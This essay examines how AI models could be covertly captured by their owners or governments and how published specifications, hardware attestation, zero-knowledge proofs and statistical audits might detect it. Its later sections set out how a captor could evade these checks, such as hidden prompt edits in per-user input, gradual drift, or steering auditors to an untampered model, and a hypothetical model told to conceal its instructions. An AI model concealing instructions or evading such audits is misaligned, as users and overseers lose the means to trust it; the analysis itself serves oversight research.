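Rival closed providers are a simpler hedge, because they already exist, keep their models up to date and don't have to publish anything. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one provider and prevent any one person from directing enough of these systems to stage a coup. It concedes that a powerful leader could remove many such protections before seizing power, though some would be hard for one person to remove alone.

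The Pentagon adopted part of this advice for a different reason. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Emil Michael said it would "never again" depend on a single model, according to Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says*. He said it couldn't simply switch on another model, because connecting one to classified systems takes a lot of work. A second provider therefore helps in an emergency only if the buyer has already done that work. An Oracle executive said defence officials were asking cloud companies to make their services easier to connect, and wanted to replace Anthropic with four model providers.

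By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight developers, which Michael said would let it use their tools "for all lawful use cases". Having eight suppliers protects the department if any one of them refuses, but it does less for citizens who want companies to be able to refuse, since all eight accepted the same broad terms.

For ordinary users, having several providers protects well against capture by a single owner. People who disliked Musk's changes to Grok could switch to ChatGPT the same day. Suppose that each provider has an independent 10% chance of being captured by its owner, and that there is a 5% chance that one government captures them all. Someone with a single provider then has a 14.5% chance of having no uncaptured service. A second provider reduces this to about 6%, but four reduce it only to about 5%, because adding providers doesn't lower the risk that one government captures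 them all.

American providers share that risk. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* describes federal reviews of new models as voluntary only in name, since the government can threaten export controls against a company that doesn't co-operate. The June order named only Anthropic, so its foreign customers could move to OpenAI or Google. An order covering all three would have left those customers with providers outside the United States or whatever weights they could already run.

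## Published specifications and proof that a provider follows them

Escrow and rival providers give people somewhere to go after a capture. It might be cheaper to make the capture visible, so that customers, journalists and courts could object before anyone had to leave. A developer could publish a specification, a document stating how it wants its model to behave, and then prove that the model follows it. The proof would have to establish three things:

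1. The document is public, and so is every change to it.
2. The model that people use is the one that somebody tested.
3. That model behaves as the document describes.

### Public documents and their changes

Few companies have even published a specification. Chan counts only OpenAI and Anthropic in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*. xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, but these contain instructions for one product and don't describe how the company trains the model.

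OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. "Root" rules come only from the document itself, and nothing can override them. OpenAI's system messages rank next, followed by instructions from businesses that build on the model, users' requests, and weak defaults. The document opens with "red-line principles" that bind the company. OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models for persecution, mass surveillance or manipulation, or for "eroding participation in civic processes". In its own consumer products, it also promises to disclose significant changes it makes through system messages or because of local law. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that the company will never use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity.

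These promises address capture by an owner fairly directly but are weaker against a state. The document forbids OpenAI from adapting ChatGPT to a country in ways that override its more important principles, "except as it relates to legal compliance". A government could use that exception by passing a law about how chatbots must describe Taiwan.

Anthropic relies less on rules and prefers to cultivate judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that this makes a model's behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate. It is easier for an auditor to show that a model broke a rule than that it used poor judgement. The constitution is more explicit than OpenAI's document that the company itself could capture a model's values. It asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately.

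| | On concentrating power | What it leaves out | Record of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Red lines against mass surveillance, manipulation and undermining civic life | Test models without safeguards; other businesses need not make the same promises to their users | Dated versions and a list of changes |
| Anthropic's constitution | Claude should refuse to help, even if Anthropic asks | Some specialised models | A dated document that Anthropic expects to revise |
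| xAI's published prompts | Nothing in the edits described here | Training | Each edit, word for word |

The omissions may include the most dangerous uses. Anthropic wrote its constitution for general-access models and says that some specialised ones "don't fully fit" it. Claude Gov, the version in the Pentagon dispute, is presumably one of these. Forethought wants specifications to require AI systems that do AI research to refuse to insert secret loyalties into their successors. Those systems would do much of their work inside AI companies, but both documents mainly cover models that customers use.

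A good change record lets outsiders spot small changes. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the version of 29 October 2026 with its predecessor and found that the red-line principles were unchanged, but that OpenAI had moved the rule about controlling an AI agent's side effects from the root level to one that users can override. OpenAI disclosed this in its own list of changes. xAI's record is even more exact. In July 2025, Grok had searched the web for its own surname and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme. Willison links to the edit that instructed Grok not to trust outside sources about its identity, and notes that xAI later added "even when asked".

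Changes made outside the specification are harder to follow because reading it does not reveal them. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced a new system prompt for one model's personality and described its effect, but did not give the text. The same month, OpenAI accidentally reduced another model's thinking time under one setting and took 25 days to restore it.

Observers can't treat every revision as a warning of capture. OpenAI updated its published specification at least five times between September 2025 and October 2026, mostly for ordinary reasons such as protecting teenagers. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is far too early for Anthropic to make its constitution hard to amend, because the first drafts are bound to contain mistakes. But if the constitution stays easy to amend, anyone who later captured the company could easily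 amend it too.

### Attestation

Publishing a specification or prompt does not prove that the provider uses it. xAI could post one prompt on GitHub and run another. Chan points out that the company's August 2025 risk framework describes no measures against unauthorised prompt changes, although xAI had blamed such a change for Grok's remarks about South Africa that May.

Attestation is cryptographic evidence that a particular program or model is running on a machine. For a language model, it could work like this:

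1. After the tests, the developer computes a fingerprint of the weights, a short string that would change completely if anyone altered a single weight. It does the same for the serving software and the system prompt, and enters all three in a public log that nobody can edit afterwards.
2. When a server starts, a protected part of its processor fingerprints each program before running it. The program that loads the model then fingerprints the weights and the prompt.
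3. The user's software sends the server a random number. The processor signs this number and the fingerprints with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The number stops the provider from replaying an old signature.
4. The user's software checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compares the fingerprints with the log. If they match, it sends the question through an encrypted connection that ends inside the measured machine.

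Without that last condition, the provider could show the user a compliant server and send the question to a different one. Attestation doesn't reveal the weights, so it would suit closed models too. It would also help people who use an open-weight model through a host, because they could compare the fingerprint with that of the published file.

Hardware attestation replaces trust in the provider with trust in the chip's manufacturer. A government with power over the manufacturer could demand a key and forge signatures. The provider also has physical access to the machines and can try to extract a key from them. Most people use the provider's own app, which could display a green tick without checking anything, so somebody else has to write the checking software.

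Chan suggests that developers announce plans to attest to their system prompts. He expects some loss of performance, and thinks a company might accept it only if it knew its rivals were doing the same.

### Proofs and spot checks

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the chip. The provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties the provider to one set of weights. It then supplies an answer with a proof that those weights produced it from the given input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

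Running a model is a long series of additions and multiplications. The provider encodes the intermediate results in a polynomial, an expression such as 3x² + 2x + 7. If every step is correct, the polynomial satisfies a certain equation for every value of x. Otherwise, the two sides of the equation are different polynomials, which can be equal for no more values of x than their degree, the highest power of x. The checker tests one value at random. If the degree is a million and the checker chooses among 10^18 values, a false calculation has at most a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing.

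Errors are therefore negligible. The main obstacle is that encoding every step takes far more computing than producing the answer, so a provider could not practically prove every reply from a large model. It could instead commit to all its answers and let an outside auditor choose some at random for it to prove.

Suppose that a proof costs 1,000 times as much as an answer, and that a provider gives ten million answers a day. Proving 1,000 of them would add 10% to its computing bill. If the provider alters a share f of its answers, the chance that n random checks catch at least one is

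1 − (1 − f)^n

| Share of answers altered | Chance of detection in a day | Chance of detection in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | More than 99.9% | Almost certain |
| 0.01% | About 10% | About 95% |

These costs are illustrative, but the pattern holds for any figures. Spot checks are good at catching a change that affects everyone, but much worse at catching one that targets a few dissidents or that the provider needs for only a day.

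### Tests for a swapped model

Attestation and proofs both need the provider's cooperation, but a statistical test like Kröger and Barkett's only needs someone to send the service questions. It compares the live service's answers with ones collected earlier from the tested model.

The work depends on the size of the change. Suppose that the tested model mentions Taiwan's elections in a share p₁ of its answers and the live one in a share p₂. To detect the difference 80% of the time, with a false alarm 5% of the time, the auditor needs roughly this many answers from each:

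n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

An auditor needs 17 answers from each version to detect a fall in the share from 90% to 50%, but 385 from each to detect a fall from 60% to 50%. A captor who changes a model by a few points at a time can therefore force the auditor to collect many more answers to detect each change, although an auditor who keeps the original answers for comparison will eventually detect the cumulative change.

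Real tests, including Kröger and Barkett's, compare whole answers instead of one fact. If the answers differ, the test still doesn't show why. The provider may have retrained the model, edited the prompt, or rounded the weights to save memory. A provider that recognises an auditor's account can also send that account's questions to the original model, so auditors need to use ordinary accounts and vary their wording.

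### How well models follow their specifications

Even if the tested model is the one running, it may not behave as the document describes. *SpecEval* (2025) turned developers' published statements into 2,360 test prompts and had language models judge the answers of 16 models from six companies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's constitution at the time, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79%. GPT-4.1 did worse on some important statements, including the one about avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI's models did better at presenting a range of political opinions and at refusing without judging the user.

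*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a more recent test by OpenAI itself. Guo and Wolfe divided the Model Spec into 225 clauses and wrote 596 short conversations to test them. GPT-5 Thinking, another OpenAI model, graded each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7. Guo and Wolfe counted a reply as compliant if its median grade was 6 or 7.

| Model | Replies that complied |
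|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The improvement since GPT-4o is probably real, though some of it comes from Guo and Wolfe judging old models by a newer document. With 596 prompts, a score of 87% has a margin of error of nearly three points, so the small drop after GPT-5 Thinking may be due to chance.

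This test is far too coarse to detect capture. It averages fewer than three prompts per clause, and a model that always broke one clause, perhaps the one on political objectivity, would lose less than half a percentage point overall. The prompts are also simple and everyday, whereas a captor's instructions might take effect only in unusual conversations. Guo and Wolfe acknowledge that their collection gives a "low-resolution view" and say that OpenAI has denser tests for particular subjects.

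Accidental violations of a specification also make deliberate ones easier to deny. OpenAI writes its specification up to three months ahead of its models' behavior, and 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the models do not yet fully meet the October version. Training can also teach a model the wrong lesson, and it cannot cover every situation. If more than a tenth of a model's replies break the rules by accident, a provider can plausibly claim that a deliberately slanted answer was an accident too.

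Chan proposes that developers publish results for each behaviour, before and after release, along with a list of serious violations and what they did about them. A sudden drop in the results for one behaviour would then stand out. He also warns that a company that has to report its failures may write vaguer promises or leave out the hard ones. A company that had built a secret loyalty into its model would be unlikely to mention it in the specification, so a perfect score wouldn't rule out a secret loyalty.

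European rules already require some disclosure. According to Chan, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has developers send their specifications to the AI Office, so an outside body has a copy to compare with later versions. Developers' duty to document adherence to their specifications probably covers only behaviour linked to the risks the code lists, such as manipulation.

### A secret change to the system prompt

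Suppose a provider publishes its specification and its system prompt, and its owner wants permission to sell the service in China. An engineer adds a sentence to the live prompt instructing the model to call Taiwan a province of China and never to mention the instruction. Nobody changes the weights or the published files. The next day, a student asks the model whether Taiwan is an independent country.

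| Check | Would it catch the change? |
|---|---|
| Comparing versions of the published files | No, because they haven't changed |
| Attestation of the weights alone | No, because these are the tested weights |
| Attestation that includes the prompt | Yes, the next time independent software connects |
| Zero-knowledge proof covering the whole input | Yes, at the first spot check |
| Statistical test with questions about Taiwan | Probably, but it wouldn't show the cause |
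| Statistical test on other subjects | Unreliably |
| A broad adherence test such as OpenAI's | Probably not, because it has too few questions on any one subject |

Attestation of the prompt is the best check here because it is quick and doesn't depend on guessing the subject. But part of the input differs for every user, such as the date, saved memories and search results. The fingerprint of that part can't be in a public log, so the engineer could put the new sentence there. To prevent this, the provider would have to publish the source code of the software that assembles the input, because a fingerprint shows only that the software is unchanged, and outsiders need the code to confirm what it can insert.

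If the owner had retrained the model instead, attestation would still show that the weights had changed. But providers replace their weights every few months, and each replacement would have a proper entry in the log. Outsiders would know when the weights changed but not how, and would have to go back to testing the model's answers.

### What detection cannot do

If a monitor had exposed the new sentence on Tuesday morning, the student could have switched to another provider. But if the same government had power over every provider, she would have learned that her model was compromised and had no other to use. Publicity might still help her in a country with independent courts and a free press, where people can force a company to reverse a change. Where they can't, detection is useful only to someone who has or can get a copy of a different model.

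A government can also avoid detection by changing the specification. A Chinese provider could write the government's content rules into a public document, log every revision, attest to its weights and prompt, and score 100% for adherence. It would pass all three parts of the proof and still give the student the Chinese government's answer. In the United States, a law could have a similar effect on ChatGPT through the exception for legal compliance, and OpenAI could disclose the change as it promised.

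Detection could still strengthen other protections. An escrow holder needs a trigger that is hard to fake, and a mismatch between the live prompt and the public log is much clearer evidence than a shift in the model's answers. Checking the prompt against the log would not help if the captor logged every change properly.

The specifications would also survive. OpenAI and Anthropic have given up their copyright in these documents, so anyone may copy and use them. If a government forced Anthropic to rewrite its constitution, other people could keep the January 2026 text and use it to train an open-weight model. Anthropic's experiments suggest that training on such documents improves behaviour somewhat. The new model would be no more capable than the open-weight model they started with, which they would need to have already.
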